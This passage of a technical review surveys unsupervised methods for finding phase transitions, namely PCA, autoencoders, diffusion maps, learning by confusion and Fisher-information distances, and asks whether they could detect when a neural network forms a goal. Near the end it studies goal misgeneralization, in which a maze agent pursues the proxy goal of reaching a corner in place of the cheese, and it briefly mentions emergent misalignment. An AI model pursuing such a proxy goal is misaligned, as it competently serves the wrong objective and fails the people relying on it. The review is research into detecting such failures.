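The projection of a configuration onto the uniform direction is the sum of its spins divided by √N, which equals √N times its magnetisation. Real datasets contain configurations from different temperatures, so m² in the formula becomes its average over the data. If half the configurations have m = 0.9 and half have m = 0, the leading share is still 41 per cent.

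*Discovering Phase Transitions with Unsupervised Learning* (Wang, 2016) applied PCA to simulated Ising configurations, 100 at each of 14 temperatures from 1.6 to 2.9. The algorithm had no information about the temperatures or which spins were neighbours. One component dominated, and its weights were nearly equal across the grid. As the grid grew from 400 to 6,400 sites, the configurations separated into three groups when plotted on the first two components, with hot configurations in the middle and the two kinds of cold configuration on either side.

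In a second, harder experiment, Wang kept the numbers of up and down spins equal, which fixes the magnetisation at zero. The critical temperature is unchanged, but the cold phase now consists of two bands of opposite spin that run across the grid either horizontally or vertically. Wang did not know beforehand which quantity would indicate this transition. PCA returned four leading components, whose weights formed a sine wave and a cosine wave along each axis, with one wavelength spanning the grid. Each axis needs both waves because the bands can appear at any position along it.

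When Wang plotted the four scores against one another, the cold configurations surrounded the hot ones in roughly circular clouds. This suggested adding up the squares of the scores:

y₁² + y₂² + y₃² + y₄²

The sum is a structure factor, a measure of how strongly the spins vary at a given wavelength, and it falls as the temperature rises. This is a small but real discovery, since Wang had not known the answer. But PCA found only the four waves, and Wang chose to use the squares after looking at the plots.

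### What variance misses

*Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Hu, Singh and Scalettar, 2017) tested PCA on a wider range of models and found that its components correspond to waves. This is because, if the edges of the grid wrap around, the covariance of two spins depends only on the displacement between them, and waves are always eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix. PCA on raw spins therefore ranks wave patterns by strength, with the uniform magnetisation as the wave of infinite wavelength.

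This works well when the order is a wave pattern. For the Ising magnet, the second component peaked near the transition, and extrapolating the peak to an infinite grid gave a transition temperature of 2.278 ± 0.015 (the exact value is 2.269). A magnet on a triangular grid whose neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions does not order at any non-zero temperature. PCA still found two patterns in it that theorists already knew would appear if a small extra interaction were present. Hu and colleagues consider this ability to detect incipient order one of the method's possible strengths.

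PCA found no dominant component in the raw spins of a model in which each spin can be +1, −1 or 0. Two neighbouring non-zero spins raise the energy, whatever their signs, so at low temperatures zeros and non-zeros tend to alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. But the signs are random, so the average of sᵢsⱼ is zero for every pair of sites, and the covariance matrix does not show the checkerboard pattern. When Hu and colleagues squared every spin before applying PCA, dominant components appeared.

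Even then, the checkerboard pattern was only the second component. The first was the fraction of non-zero sites, which falls from two thirds at high temperature to below one half at low temperature. The checkerboard pattern changes more in relative terms, but it accounts for less of the total variance. PCA ranks quantities by how much they vary, so an important quantity can rank low. In a neural network, a quantity that determines which objective the network pursues could similarly account for a tiny share of the variance in its activations.

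This model also has no phase transition. Its specific heat peaks near T = 0.8, but the peak does not grow as the grid gets larger, so the change is a crossover. PCA on the squared spins still separated hot configurations from cold ones, so a dominant component alone is not evidence of a transition. Hu and colleagues proposed looking at the shape of the plot instead. The points split into branches, one for each ordered state, at a transition that breaks a symmetry but not at a crossover. This criterion classified the model correctly, but it fails for transitions that break no symmetry, such as the one in the vortex model discussed below.

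### Autoencoders

PCA can only form weighted sums of its inputs, but an autoencoder does not have this restriction. Its encoder network compresses each configuration to a few numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder network reconstructs the configuration from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error.

Suppose the encoder can pass only one number to the decoder. If that number is a magnetisation of 0.9, the decoder can give each spin a 95 per cent chance of being up, which reduces the average penalty per spin from ln 2 (0.69) to 0.20. In a hot configuration, the spins are close to random, so no single number helps much. The magnetisation is therefore a very useful number to pass on across a dataset that includes both phases.

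*Unsupervised learning of phase transitions* (Wetzel, 2017) tested this with a variational autoencoder, which adds a penalty that keeps the latent variables close to a standard bell curve. The network was trained on 28-by-28 Ising configurations at temperatures from 0 to 5, and its single latent variable was almost a linear function of the magnetisation. For an antiferromagnet, where neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, the latent variable tracked the staggered magnetisation, which reverses every second spin before averaging. Wetzel also simulated a three-dimensional magnet of 2,744 spins that can each point in any direction in a plane. The autoencoder needed two latent variables for this magnet, and the length of the vector they formed tracked the size of the magnetisation.

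The reconstruction error also changed sharply near the transition in all three models. Wetzel proposes this error as a universal indicator, since it can reveal a transition even when nobody can interpret the latent variables.

In all three models, the magnetisation or its components are weighted sums of the spins, which PCA can also find. These results therefore do not show that autoencoders can find a complicated order parameter. PCA was slightly more accurate on the Ising magnet. Wetzel also had to choose the number of latent variables by experiment, although adding a second one for the Ising magnet did little harm because it stayed close to zero.

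### Anomalies and clusters

Reconstruction error can also guide the exploration of a phase diagram. In *Unsupervised phase discovery with deep anomaly detection*, Kottmann, Huembeli and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder on one small region of the diagram and measured its error everywhere else. Where the error jumps, the data no longer resemble those from the training region, which suggests a different phase.

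They applied the method to a chain of quantum particles that hop between sites and repel one another, with strength U on the same site and V on neighbouring sites. The input was the entanglement spectrum, a list of numbers describing how two parts of the chain are correlated. After one round of training in the superfluid phase, where particles flow without friction, the map of errors showed the boundaries with all the other phases and an unexpected region at small U and large V. Further calculation showed that the chain in this region separates into a superfluid part and a supersolid part, which combines frictionless flow with a crystal-like pattern.

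The choice of input limited what the method could find. When Kottmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simple correlation between pairs of sites as the input, the map no longer distinguished the Haldane insulator, a phase with topological order. Training could not have recovered this order because the correlation contains no information about it.

Other researchers group the data directly with clustering algorithms. Durr and Chakravarty (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning Eigenstate Phases of Matter*, studied a disordered chain of 12 quantum spins in which theory predicts three phases. Their first algorithm, which looks for dense groups of points and discards sparse ones as noise, found two clusters in over 98 per cent of 1,000 trials. When they ran a second algorithm with the number of clusters set to three, the points the first had discarded, which lay between the two clusters,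 became a third cluster that matched the missing phase. The resulting phase diagram agreed closely with one from a classifier trained on labelled data.

The method needed no labels, but knowing to expect three phases helped determine whether the middle region was a phase or noise. Durr and Chakravarty acknowledge that there is no predetermined correct way to cluster data, and that the clusters need not correspond to physical categories. Someone clustering neural networks by objective would usually have no theory predicting the number of groups.

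### Vortices and diffusion maps

The two-dimensional XY model is a hard test for all of these methods. Each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in the plane. The arrows can form vortices, which are points around which they turn through a full circle, and antivortices, around which they turn the other way. Vortices and antivortices stay bound in pairs below a temperature of about 0.89, in units of the coupling, and the pairs separate above it in a transition that breaks no symmetry.

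Hu and colleagues found that PCA could not extract vortices from the raw arrows, because locating a vortex requires a non-linear calculation. They therefore computed the vortices themselves and gave PCA a map with +1 for each vortex and −1 for each antivortex. No component dominated, because the signs cancelled. When the map ignored the signs, one component did dominate, and it tracked the growing number of vortices. But the points did not split into branches, so the criterion that had worked earlier would have misclassified a true transition as a crossover.

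A method given raw arrows can also be misled by their magnetisation. An infinite XY model has no magnetisation at any non-zero temperature, but a finite one does. At the transition, this magnetisation shrinks only as L^(−1/8), where L is the grid's width, so the grid must be 256 times as wide to halve it. Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017), in *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, report that both PCA and variational autoencoders learn this magnetisation when given raw arrows.

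Beach and colleagues' own experiments with labelled data suggest that labels do not solve the problem. A convolutional network trained on raw arrows became more accurate as the grid grew, but its estimates of the transition temperature showed no clear trend with size. They suspect that the network had learned a separate magnetisation threshold for each grid size. When they trained it on maps of vortices, the estimates moved towards the correct temperature as the grid grew.

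Diffusion maps handle the raw arrows better. Consider a ring of arrows. Its winding number is how many full turns the arrows make as one goes once around the ring, and no smooth change can alter it. Now take three configurations:

- In A, every arrow points east.
- In B, every arrow points north.
- In C, the arrows make one full turn.

A and B have winding number 0, and C has winding number 1. A natural measure of the distance between two configurations is one minus the average cosine of the angle between corresponding arrows. This average is zero both for A and B and for A and C, so both distances are 1, and distance alone does not show that A and B belong together.

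However, a chain of slightly rotated configurations connects A to B, and no such chain of small steps connects A to C. Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer (2018), in *Identifying topological order via unsupervised machine learning*, used this fact by defining a random walk over the dataset. The probability of stepping from configuration x to configuration x′ is

P(x, x′) = K(x, x′) / Σ K(x, x″), with K(x, x′) = exp(−d(x, x′)/ε)

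where d is the distance just described, the sum runs over all configurations x″ in the dataset, and ε sets how far a step can reach. If ε is small, a walker can get from A to B in many short steps but almost never reaches C. Each group that the walker cannot leave adds one eigenvalue very close to 1 to the matrix P. Counting these eigenvalues gives the number of groups, and the corresponding eigenvectors show which configurations belong to which.

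The test on the two-dimensional model used 2,500 configurations of 1,024 arrows, with 500 from each of five combinations of winding numbers along the two axes. The method found five groups at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 and only one at 1.0. Below the transition, it sorted every configuration correctly. Comparing the spread of the five leading eigenvalues with the gap to the sixth gave a transition temperature of 0.90 ± 0.05.

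This is impressive for a method with no formula for the winding number, but Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer had deliberately included the five groups in the data, so the method recovered a known structure. It also detects the transition by the breakdown of the grouping, which could happen for other reasons. With too few configurations, for example, even members of the same group would be too far apart for the walker to move between them.

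Later work has extended the approach. *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* (2025) describes how it separated the phases of an Ising gauge theory, and Zhu (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Quantum Phase Transitions for Bose-Hubbard lattice systems*, applied it to particles on a lattice, both in their ground states and away from equilibrium. Teng, Sachdev and Scheurer (2023), in *Classifying topological neural network quantum states via diffusion maps*, used it to detect topological order in quantum states represented by small neural networks. They computed the similarity of two states from the networks' parameters, but had to account for different parameters describing the same state. A diffusion map of trained networks would face the same problem, since a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes.

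### Autonomous phase discovery

In all of this work, physicists chose the range of temperatures or couplings to sample. With many couplings, an even sweep is impossible, because ten values for each of 50 couplings would require 10⁵⁰ points. In *Autonomous phase discovery*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of which points to sample. They studied ground states, the lowest-energy states of quantum systems, whose phase depends on a list of coupling strengths θ.

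1. Compute ground states near an arbitrary starting point, train an autoencoder on them, and average their latent vectors to get a centre μ.
2. Compute the ground state at the current θ and encode it as a latent vector z(θ).
3. Change θ in the direction that most quickly increases the distance between z(θ) and μ. This is possible because the program that computes the ground state is differentiable, so it can also calculate how the state responds to each coupling.
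4. If the gradient blows up, treat this as a phase boundary, return to the last good step, and jump ahead in the same direction. At many boundaries, the energy gap above the ground state closes, and the state's response to the couplings grows as one over the gap.
5. If the gradient vanishes, compute new ground states around the current point, add them to the training data, retrain the autoencoder, and update μ.

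Zhou and colleagues first tried this on three small models. The search crossed the transition of a 10-spin quantum Ising chain from both sides, and also crossed the transition of a gauge theory with topological order on a 2-by-3 lattice. In a 20-spin chain with two couplings, one run passed through all five phases. One of these phases exists only on a line in the space of couplings, so the search could not settle there. That phase appeared only as a point where the gradient diverged, as it also does at an ordinary phase boundary.

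The latent vectors suggest a difference between local and topological order. Two principal components accounted for 80.8 per cent of the latent variance for the Ising chain but 22.6 per cent for the gauge theory. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the gauge theory's lack of a local order parameter. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven, because the latent vectors had 10 entries for the Ising chain and 30 for the gauge theory. If the variance were spread evenly across the entries, two components would account for 20 per cent of it for the Ising chain and 6.7 per cent for the gauge theory.

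The main test used a model with 50 couplings. An integer called the Chern number, which counts how many times a field of directions wraps around a sphere, labels the model's topological phases, or sectors. Nobody has a complete list of the Chern numbers this model can produce. Zhou and colleagues compared the search with random sampling of the couplings, allowing each method the same number of ground-state evaluations.

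| Evaluations | Sectors found by the search | Sectors found by random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (median of five runs) | 207 | 139 |
| 1,500,000 (five runs combined) | 283 | 160 |

The 283 sectors included all 160 that random sampling found, and another million random samples found only eight more. Most of the advantage came from rare sectors. If a sector occupies one millionth of the sampling distribution, 300,000 random draws have a 74 per cent chance of missing it, whereas a search can enter it from a neighbouring sector. On a second model with up to 200 known phases, the search found as many as 25 more phases than random sampling.

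This is strong evidence that distance in latent space can guide a search towards unfamiliar phases, but weaker evidence that the system can identify the phases it finds. The search returned a list of couplings, with no formula for an order parameter and no count of the phases. Zhou and colleagues counted the sectors afterwards by calculating each point's Chern number with an established method. They acknowledge that the comparison would be undefined without an exactly computable label. The long searches also used a modified procedure that pushed the search away from recently visited points and left out the jumps at phase boundaries, so they provide little evidence about whether those jumps work at scale.

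Known invariants may also have influenced the design. The settings for the 50-coupling model came from a tournament among 27 trial configurations, apparently scored by their lead over random sampling. One finalist led by 9 but trailed by 1 on new random seeds. The published results use only seeds that were not used in the selection, which guards against lucky scores of this kind.

The input data also contained no information about two of the couplings. The autoencoder received the field of directions on a 32-by-32 grid, and these couplings multiply waves that complete exactly 16 cycles across it. Such a wave, sin(16k), is zero at every grid point k = 2πj/32. The two couplings could still affect the Chern number, which Zhou and colleagues computed on a much finer grid.

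The search also used roughly a thousand evaluations for each new sector, and nearly all the states it computed belonged to sectors it had already visited. For a neural network, where one evaluation might mean a complete training run, this would take too much computation in all but the smallest cases.

### Has any method found a new phase?

Dawid and colleagues wrote in their 2022 review that nobody had yet used unsupervised classification to discover a novel phase of matter. Whether this is still true depends on what counts as novel and how much of the discovery must come from the unsupervised step.

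The phase-separated region that Kottmann and colleagues found in 2020 is a weak candidate for a new discovery. They described it as new to the best of their knowledge, but a 2021 follow-up by Kottmann, Haller and colleagues, *Supersolid-Superfluid phase separation in the extended Bose-Hubbard model*, credited earlier work by Batrouni and colleagues with finding phase separation in the same model. The autoencoder was still useful because it drew attention to something its users did not expect.

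Zhou and colleagues' search supplied explicit examples for 132 of their 283 sectors that the simple constructions they tried could not reach. But the sectors belong to a well-understood family, and their Chern numbers ran from −192 to 188, a range that simple constructions already exceed at both ends.

The best candidate comes from an experiment on a 13-by-13 array of atoms. In *Machine learning discovery of new phases in programmable quantum simulator snapshots*, Miles, Samajdar and colleagues (2021) analysed 250 snapshots of the array at each setting of the lasers and the spacing. They converted the snapshots into 256 wave strengths, reduced these to 10 principal components, and grouped the settings with a clustering algorithm, which returned six clusters, one disordered and five others. An earlier manual analysis of the same data had found only three ordered phases.

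The first two components resembled the known order parameters of two of those phases, and the fifth resembled that of a "rhombic" phase that theorists had predicted but nobody had detected in the experiment. Another cluster corresponded to a phase in which only the atoms along the edge of the array are ordered. Miles and colleagues needed a second, supervised stage to identify the clusters, using the correlator networks described earlier and adjusting the training points by hand. The unsupervised stage had nevertheless indicated the extra phases before anyone had labelled them.

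The new region that de Schoulepnikoff and colleagues found in atomic-array data is another, more recent candidate. Unsupervised analysis can also provide evidence against a supposed phase. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Quantum Materials* (2026), Beveridge and colleagues used it to argue that a disputed phase between two well-established ones may be only a temporary crossover.

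Unsupervised methods have therefore found phases that experimenters had missed, and the edge-ordered phase is arguably new. But in none of these cases did the method identify a new kind of order without help.

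## Detecting a transition from changes in a distribution

Researchers can also locate a transition by finding the value of a control parameter at which the distribution of the data changes fastest. They need samples from many values of the parameter and a record of which value each sample came from, but they don't need phase labels or a formula for the order parameter.

### Learning by confusion

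*Learning phase transitions by confusion* (van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind:

1. Choose a trial boundary somewhere in the range of temperatures.
2. Label every configuration below it 0 and every configuration above it 1, whether or not the boundary is right.
3. Train a classifier on these labels and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat for other boundaries and plot the accuracy against the boundary.

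Suppose there are 100 equally spaced temperatures, the true transition comes after the 60th, and the classifier can tell the two phases apart but not temperatures within a phase. With the boundary after temperature 60, it scores 100 per cent. With the boundary after temperature 40, configurations from temperatures 41 to 60 look like those from 1 to 40 but have the opposite label. The classifier does best by giving the whole cold phase its majority label, which gets 20 temperatures wrong and scores 80 per cent. The score is lowest, at 70 per cent, when the boundary splits the cold phase in half. Near either end of the range, almost all the data have the same label, so the accuracy approaches 100 per cent regardless of where the transition is. The plot of accuracy against boundary position is therefore shaped like a W, and its middle peak marks the transition.

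For a range from a to b with a transition at c, the accuracy at a boundary c′ between a and c is

1 − min(c′ − a, c − c′)/(b − a)

Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues divide by c − a instead, which gives the accuracy within the cold phase alone.

On a 20-by-20 Ising magnet, the middle peak was at the exact critical temperature, while on a 10-by-10 grid it was slightly off. A harder test used a chain of 12 quantum spins in which strong disorder prevents the chain from reaching thermal equilibrium. PCA showed no clear clusters in these data, but the confusion method gave a W-shaped curve with its middle peak at a disorder strength of about 3, in units of the coupling, which agreed with earlier work. On random data with no structure, the middle peak disappeared, leaving a V.

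The random data are a useful control because they show that the procedure does not produce a middle peak by itself. But van Nieuwenburg and colleagues stopped training when a clear W had formed, and someone who did not expect a W would not have known when to stop. They also report that the training settings were essential to success.

The method can also locate every transition in a range that contains several, according to *Confusion-driven machine learning of structural phases of a flexible, magnetic Stockmayer polymer* (2025). *The Learning by Confusion approach to identification of discontinuous phase transitions* (2022) reports that it has more trouble with discontinuous transitions, at which two phases coexist. The method can also detect changes in the data that are not physical phase transitions, according to *Exploring neural network training strategies to determine phase transitions*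 (2020).

Training a separate classifier for every boundary is slow. In *Fast Detection of Phase Transitions with Multi-Task Learning-by-Confusion*, Arnold, Schäfer and Lörch (2023) instead trained a single network with one output per boundary. They also gave the two classes equal weight, which removes the outer arms of the W because a classifier can no longer score well by always choosing the more common label.

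They then tried the method outside physics, on pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced for the prompt "technology of the year" followed by a year from 1900 to 2049. The classifier's error dipped between 1929 and 1930, in the 1990s, and between 2021 and 2022. The last dip may reflect the end of the generator's training data, which contained pictures of real technology only up to about 2022. No theory predicts when the changes should occur, so nobody can check these dates as they could a critical temperature.

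### Predicting the control parameter

A second method trains a network to estimate the control parameter from a sample. Where the samples change quickly as the parameter varies, the average estimate should too, so a steep slope in the average estimate indicates a transition.

Greplova, Valenti and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised identification of topological order using predictive models*, applied this to the two-dimensional version of Wegner's model, which has no local order parameter. They trained a convolutional network to predict the inverse temperature β = 1/T from a configuration, using 100 values of β, and computed

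D(β) = d(predicted β)/dβ

At very low temperatures, nearly every square has the right product of spins, so the network has little information to tell temperatures apart and its estimate stops tracking the true value. D(β) peaked at a crossover whose position shifted logarithmically with grid size, as theory predicts.

Greplova and colleagues then reproduced the network's behaviour without a network, by tabulating how often each energy occurred at each β and taking the most likely β for a given energy. The energy in this model depends only on the number of squares with the wrong product, so the network needed no information about extended loops. Carrasquilla and Melko's classifier had used the same local cue.

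The method also located a true topological transition in a quantum model called the toric code with an added field. The input was simulated measurements of the spins along one direction. In the first direction that Greplova and colleagues examined, the topological transition appears as an ordinary change from disordered to ordered spins, so the choice of measurement made the problem easier.

### Distinguishability and Fisher information

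Both methods depend on how easily one can tell samples from different settings apart. For two distributions p and q over the same possible outcomes x, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a sample is equally likely to come from either distribution, the best possible classifier makes an error with probability ½(1 − TV). The accuracy of a confusion classifier with equally weighted classes can therefore be used to estimate the total variation distance between the two sides, though an imperfect classifier underestimates it (Arnold, Lörch and colleagues, 2023, *Machine learning phase transitions*).

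Now shrink the two sides until each contains a single setting, T and T + δ. The relevant quantity becomes the Fisher information,

F(T) = Σ P(x|T) [∂ ln P(x|T)/∂T]²

which is large when a small change in T causes large proportional changes in the probabilities. For small δ, the total variation distance is at most ½δ√F. The prediction method has a similar limit. A standard result in statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, implies that the slope of the average estimate divided by the estimates' standard deviation cannot exceed √F. Arnold and colleagues checked both limits on a 60-by-60 Ising magnet, where the indicators from the two methods peaked at the same temperature as √F.

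For a magnet at varying temperature, the Fisher information equals C/T², where C is the heat capacity, the rate at which the average energy rises with temperature. Physicists have long used peaks in the heat capacity to find transitions. The new methods need only samples, so they are useful when nobody can calculate the heat capacity or its equivalent. But they share the heat capacity's limitations. In the XY model, the heat capacity peaks away from the true transition, and the peaks from the neural-network methods appear at the same wrong temperature.

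This also helps explain why a better classifier isn't necessarily closer to an order parameter. In *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors for the detection of phase transitions* (2022), Arnold and Schäfer concluded that high-capacity networks measure changes in the distribution of energies, while low-capacity networks seem to learn order parameters. The energy contains all the information a configuration carries about temperature, so a perfect classifier needs nothing else.

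The location of the peak also depends on the scale of the control parameter. In *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum*, Issa and Scalettar (2026) explain why for the original version of the method, in which the classes have unequal weights. Moving the boundary past a temperature transfers the samples at that temperature from one class to the other. The classifier's predictions for those samples become correct if they match the new class and wrong otherwise. The accuracy therefore peaks where the best possible classifier assigns half of the samples at the boundary to each class. In four magnetic models, this point was close to the maximum of the Fisher information.

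However, Fisher information depends on the scale used for the temperature T. It is C/T² if the samples are evenly spaced in T, C if evenly spaced in ln T, and CT² if evenly spaced in 1/T. On a 32-by-32 Ising magnet, these three choices gave different estimates of the critical temperature, with the largest error about twice the smallest.

The three estimates converge as the magnet grows, but a training run has no agreed equivalent of a larger magnet. If s is the training step, the Fisher information with respect to ln s is s² times the Fisher information with respect to s. Switching to a logarithmic axis can therefore move a peak in the Fisher information to a later step or create a new one. Researchers should at least check that a supposed transition appears on both linear and logarithmic axes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt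 changes during training that are visible on a linear axis, although it uses hand-chosen word statistics.

### Three distances and a worked example

Total variation belongs to a family of distances called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. They all obey the data-processing inequality, which means that summarising the outcomes cannot increase the distance. If two sets of texts differ in their first words, the full texts must differ at least as much. The reverse does not hold, since texts with the same first words may differ later on.

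Two other members of the family matter here. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

The linear dissimilarity starts from the probability that an ideal classifier gives to the correct side, doubles it, subtracts 1, and averages the result over samples from both sides. This simplifies to

D = ½ Σ (p − q)²/(p + q)

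Suppose the agent that might seek either red things or round things repeatedly chooses between a red cube and a blue ball. At one checkpoint, it chooses the cube with probability 0.9 and the ball with probability 0.1. At a later checkpoint, these probabilities are reversed.

- The total variation distance is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. An ideal classifier that saw one choice could name the checkpoint correctly 90 per cent of the time.
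- For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, m is (0.5, 0.5). Each half of the formula gives ½(0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.184, for a total of about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.
- The linear dissimilarity is ½(0.8²/1 + 0.8²/1) = 0.64, out of a maximum of 1.

For two settings a small distance δ apart, JS is approximately Fδ²/8 and D is approximately Fδ²/4, so either one determines the Fisher information F. Total variation shrinks in proportion to δ, and F gives only an upper bound on it.

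The choice of distance can matter for rare behaviour. The total variation distance is 0.01 whether the probability of an action rises from 1 to 2 per cent or from 50 to 51 per cent. The linear dissimilarity is about 17 times larger for the first change than for the second.

### Text from language models

In 2024, Arnold and colleagues applied these distances to text generated by language models, an early step in extending the method from matter to neural networks. A language model can calculate the exact probability of any text it might produce, so they didn't need to train a classifier. They generated thousands of short texts at each value of a control parameter. For each trial boundary, they averaged the probabilities over the L nearest values on each side and computed the linear dissimilarity between the two averages. A larger L reveals broader changes, while L = 1 compares only neighbouring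 values.

The first control parameter was the integer T in the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?". Mistral-7B-Instruct and a chat-tuned version of Llama 3 both showed a clear peak around T = 42. Their base models, which had no instruction or chat tuning, showed no peak, and neither did several sizes of Pythia.

Arnold and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the tuned models can order integers and the base models cannot. The peak alone does not establish that the tuned models can, because a model that gave the wrong answer on both sides of 42 would produce the same peak. The flat curves are also weak evidence that the base models cannot, since a base model may continue the prompt without answering it.

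In the next experiment, the whole prompt was just the integer. All the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens before the model processes it. Pythia's tokenizer represents numbers in a range just below 2021 with one token, and numbers from 2021 upwards with two. Llama and Mistral, whose tokenizers follow other rules, did not have this peak. The method correctly detected a change in the Pythia models' output, but the change probably reflects how the input is encoded and tells us little about the models' knowledge or objectives. A search for goal variables could find many such changes.

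The next control parameter was the sampling temperature T, which adjusts how random the generated text is. The model samples token i, which has score zᵢ, with probability proportional to e^(zᵢ/T). For the smallest Pythia model and one prompt, the dissimilarity peaked at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Below the first peak, the model nearly always produced the same text. Between the peaks, the text varied but remained sensible, and above the second it became random.

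Arnold and colleagues suggest that the second peak is better described as a crossover than as a phase transition. They found a similar peak in a basic model that picks words by overall frequency, regardless of context. The peaks' locations also depended strongly on the prompt. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) puts a transition near 0.8. It uses correlations across long texts, whereas Arnold and colleagues used the probabilities of ten-token outputs, so the two studies may not be measuring the same change. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) objects that earlier studies, including the one by Arnold and colleagues, did not fully characterise the phases on either side.

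In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) built an artificial language from a fixed tree of rules, so they could calculate the correct probability of every next token without training a network. In texts of 1,024 tokens, varying the sampling temperature changed the strength of the correlation between distant tokens, but the correlation followed roughly a power law at every temperature they tested. They found no sign of separate ordered and disordered phases at the sizes they could simulate. Temperature can therefore change text a great deal without causing a phase transition. This does not rule out transitions in trained models, whose languages are far more complicated.

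### Changes across training checkpoints

The third control parameter, training time, is the closest to goal formation. Arnold and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints saved at intervals of 1,000 steps (they call them epochs). Their prompts were 20 passages of web text and seven very short inputs, such as "I", "?" and an empty prompt.

With L = 6, the outputs changed fastest at the start of training, and their rate of change peaked again around step 80,000. Arnold and colleagues compared histograms of the weights in the same way and found that one layer's weights also changed rapidly at about that time, while other layers had peaks around steps 20,000 and 40,000. The two changes near step 80,000 may be related, but the coincidence is not evidence that one caused the other.

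With L = 1, the short prompts gave clear peaks near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. These were outliers, where the output changed severely at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been. Arnold and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side, and concluded that the peaks did not separate two lasting phases of behaviour.

Comparing different values of L tests for this problem and takes little computation. Suppose one checkpoint's outputs have nothing in common with those of its neighbours, which are all alike. The linear dissimilarity next to it is 1 when L = 1 but only about 0.09 when L = 6, because five normal checkpoints are pooled with the abnormal one. A permanent change of the same size would give 1 in both cases.

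Some peaks appeared at different times for different prompts, which suggests that the models learned different kinds of behaviour at different stages. None of the prompts was designed to reveal an objective, and much of what changes in a model's behaviour on ordinary text during training is more basic than an objective. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed over 1,400 checkpoints and found that three simple heuristics, including word frequency, explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in word-level behaviour. A peak for a generic prompt may well reflect a change in how the model's behaviour relates to such heuristics.

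One could apply the same approach to a network's activations. However, because two checkpoints have slightly different weights, a good classifier might tell their activations apart almost perfectly even if the network behaves the same way at both. The distance would then be near its maximum at every boundary and show no peak. Summarising the activations first would avoid this, but it requires choosing what to keep. Arnold and colleagues made such a choice when they summarised the weights as a histogram, which discards each weight's position in the network.

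### Why a peak does not identify the variable

All three distances depend only on the probabilities, not on which outcomes they belong to. In the example of the cube and the ball, the result would also be 0.64 if the agent had switched from the ball to the cube, or between any other two actions with the same probabilities. A peak can therefore be used to detect when a change happened, but not to identify what changed.

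To find out what changed, researchers must compare samples from either side of the transition or use a classifier they can interpret. *Fluctuation based interpretable analysis scheme for quantum many-body snapshots* (2023) uses an interpretable classifier in physics, combining learning by confusion with a correlation-based network. For language models, researchers can start by reading texts from either side, but they must still connect any difference they find to a variable inside the network.

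Mapping a model's responses over more than one parameter can also locate abrupt changes, but it does not supply a variable that explains them. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) reconstructed the Fisher information over a two-dimensional slice of the space of inputs from which a diffusion model generates images. The map showed distinct regions with fractal boundaries and located abrupt changes in the images.

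The choice of prompts also limits what researchers can detect. If the researchers had offered the agent only red balls, every distance could have been zero even though its objective changed. Arnold and colleagues suggest automatically monitoring many prompts on different topics, which would remove the need to design a separate score for each ability. Someone would still have to choose the prompts, as researchers did when they later studied emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. More prompts would also produce more peaks of the tokenizer kind, and researchers could not distinguish those from a change of objective using the distances alone.

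## Why behaviour alone may not settle which goal a network has

Offering an agent only red balls is an extreme case. Ordinary training environments often include situations that would distinguish two goals, but those situations are rare.

### Cheese in the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies the problem in a maze environment called "cheese in the corner". A simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner in most of the training mazes. "Reach the corner" is therefore a proxy goal, a reward function that favours almost the same behaviour as the true goal in training but very different behaviour in some new situations. If the trained mouse runs straight to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere, its goal has misgeneralized. Getting lost in an unfamiliar maze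 doesn't count as goal misgeneralization, because the mouse isn't competently pursuing any goal.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues simplified the maze to an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In a share a of the episodes, the cheese appears in a random cell, and in the rest it is always in the corner. One random cell in 121 is the corner itself, so "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" have different targets in only

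a × 120/121

of all episodes. With a = 0.01, that is 0.99 per cent, and 100 episodes contain no distinguishing case about 37 per cent of the time. An observer needs about 300 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Some of the distinguishing cases are still ambiguous. If the cheese lies between the mouse and the corner, one of the shortest routes to the corner passes through the cheese, and a mouse with either goal could take it. Across all possible pairs of starting positions, the two goals require different routes in about 71 per cent of the episodes with randomly placed cheese. If only these episodes count as decisive, any 100 episodes have about a 49 per cent chance of containing none.

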